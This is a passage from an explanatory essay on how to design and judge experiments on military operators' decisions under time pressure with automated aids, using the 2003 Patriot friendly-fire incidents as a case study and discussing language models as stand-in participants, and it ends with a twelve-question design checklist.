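Kaza and colleagues dropped 10 of their 28 volunteers for finishing too few tracks, which is one of the main effects of a heavy load. Such a rule can remove the people whom a fast pace hurts most and make the rest look resistant to it. There is a case for some selection, since a navy also rejects candidates who can't keep up. It is safer to give everyone a screening test at a comfortable pace, set the pass mark before the experiment, and report the main results with and without the people who failed.

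### Quiet watches, low stakes and students

Threats are much rarer in real operations than in experiments. If one track in 1,000 were hostile, an operator who spent 12 seconds on each track would need 67 hours to see 20 hostile ones. Researchers therefore use far more threats (half of the bags in the X-ray study held a weapon), and their participants learn to expect them.

A long quiet spell may also change how people respond to a sudden raid. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report for the US Army on automated air defence, cites research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. An Army general described the job of a missile crew as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". None of the tempo experiments, from Chinnis to Kaza, began with a dull shift.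 Their participants were already busy in the slow condition, and the pace increased from there.

The stakes in simulations are also low. Participants in the Army's 1985 simulation earned six cents for each correct answer, and their errors caused no real casualties. It is hard to predict how real danger would change the errors. A frightened crew might fire sooner, while a crew afraid of killing friendly forces might wait too long, as people did in the pilot tests for Bryant and Smith's checkpoint experiment.

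Students may also make different mistakes from professionals. In *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022) contrast early laboratory research, in which college students made trivial decisions, with field studies of experts. Experts, like the Aegis officers in the Navy's analysis of real incidents, often match a situation to one they remember instead of comparing options. A student who runs out of time may still be comparing options, whereas an expert may have matched the situation to the wrong memory within seconds, in which case a longer deadline might not help.

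### The Patriot crews of 2003

The Patriot missile system allows a rare comparison between what research on automation predicted and what crews did in combat. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot unit mistook a British Tornado jet for an Iraqi missile that homes in on radars and fired at it, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. A Patriot missile later destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

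Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its soldiers, counts 11 US Patriot engagements in that war. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) destroyed friendly aircraft. Because this sample is also small, the true rate of friendly aircraft destroyed in similar engagements could be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The rate also excludes the friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone.

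John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's study of the human causes. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley calls the Tornado shot a permissible act of self-defence, given how the system had labelled the aircraft. An experimenter scoring rule compliance would therefore have rated the crew fully compliant. The crew had less than ten seconds but apparently only one urgent track to judge, so they faced severe time pressure without a high threat tempo.

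After the first incident, commanders tried to prevent another by putting the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. In the second incident, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's own seeker picked up the F/A-18. An experiment in which participants click "hostile" or "friendly" cannot reproduce this kind of mistake, because each click has only one meaning.

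Hawley did predict the general problem from existing research. In 1992 he reviewed the studies of people and automation and warned the Army against relying on the automatic mode. By his account, one of the investigators told him after the war that the 1992 paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". A warning that crews will trust a machine too much is easier to get right than a forecast of how often they will do so. Still, his warning agrees with the targeting experiments, where wrong advice did more harm when it came from a more reliable aid. The 2005 version of the paper cites that finding, from Rovira and colleagues, as one of the "ironies of automation".

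Hawley writes that operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, and that the Army assumed the operators would compensate. Nobody tested that assumption, though a simple experiment could have shown trained crews some mislabelled aircraft, given them ten seconds to respond, and counted how many errors they caught. When the Army tested improved software in 2006, errors like those of 2003 were still frequent. The soldiers in that test had not been adequately trained on the new version, which made the software hard to judge and shows that realistic tests can also have problems with their participants.

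Experiments on operators can't test some of the proposed causes of real incidents. *Machine Failing* (2024) treats decisions by procurement officials and software contractors as central to both the Patriot and Vincennes cases. It argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the Patriot malfunction, because the fault came from a disconnect between the soldiers who used the software and the contractors who wrote it. Hawley gives more weight than *Machine Failing* does to training and to a culture of trusting the system without question, but also traces the problem back to designers. A laboratory study of operators can't settle this disagreement, because all the participants use software supplied by the experimenter.

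Simplified tasks are useful because the experimenter controls the conditions. The Patriot investigators could not replay the events of 22 March with a slower track or a better-trained crew. An experimenter can show a hundred people the same mislabelled aircraft, change only the deadline, and know what each aircraft was. Another laboratory can then repeat the test to check whether the result was due to chance. A military exercise is more realistic, but it usually happens once, with few crews and many conditions changing together. Simple tasks are good for showing that a mechanism exists and in which direction it acts. To find out whether the mechanism matters in a real control room, researchers need to make the same change with trained crews, even if only a few are available.

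### Language models as stand-ins

Because trained crews are scarce, researchers may consider having a language model play the operator. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects but also found significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where people had shown none. The models also overstated the size of effects, so they would worsen the faults that small samples already have. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts and three older OpenAI models played the same crisis game, which included setting rules of engagement for an AI-enabled weapon. The models matched the experts in how often they chose 9 to 16 of the 21 possible actions, depending on the model, and describing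 a simulated player as a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference. Newer models may do better, but a model that reads a scenario as text does not have to search a radar screen or decide within ten seconds, so there is little reason to expect its errors to resemble those of a person under a deadline. Models are more useful before an experiment, for example to find confusing instructions, a use that *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) develops. Hullman and colleagues also describe statistical methods that combine a small human sample with many model answers and correct for the difference between them. These methods need real data from the people of interest, and they help little when the model predicts those people badly.

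### Questions for judging or designing a tempo experiment

1. Did the researchers vary how fast threats arrived, or only the time allowed for each one? What else changed along with it, such as the number of objects on the screen?
2. Did participants meet the conditions in different orders, and did the researchers cross pace with difficulty?
3. How many independent people or crews took part, and what is the smallest effect that this number could reliably detect? The researchers should work this out before they collect any data.
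4. How many different scenarios were there, and does the margin of error allow for variation among them as well as among people?
5. Are missed threats and false alarms reported separately, with unanswered cases in a column of their own?
6. Who was left out, and did the researchers choose the rule for leaving people out before seeing the results?
7. Could a participant break a rule and still hit the right target, and would the scoring record it? If nobody broke a rule, how many opportunities were there?
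8. Was the aid sometimes wrong, in ways that a real sensor or program might be wrong, and did anyone count how often people caught it?
9. How common were real threats, and did the experiment include a quiet period before the rush?
10. Had the participants done the real job, and for how long? If not, has anyone repeated the key comparison with people who have?
11. Did the scenarios include unusual and confusing cases, and did the researchers use several kinds of measure? Roth and colleagues recommend both, since a questionnaire can miss what a record of actions shows.
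12. Can other researchers get the results for each person and each scenario, so that they can redo the analysis?
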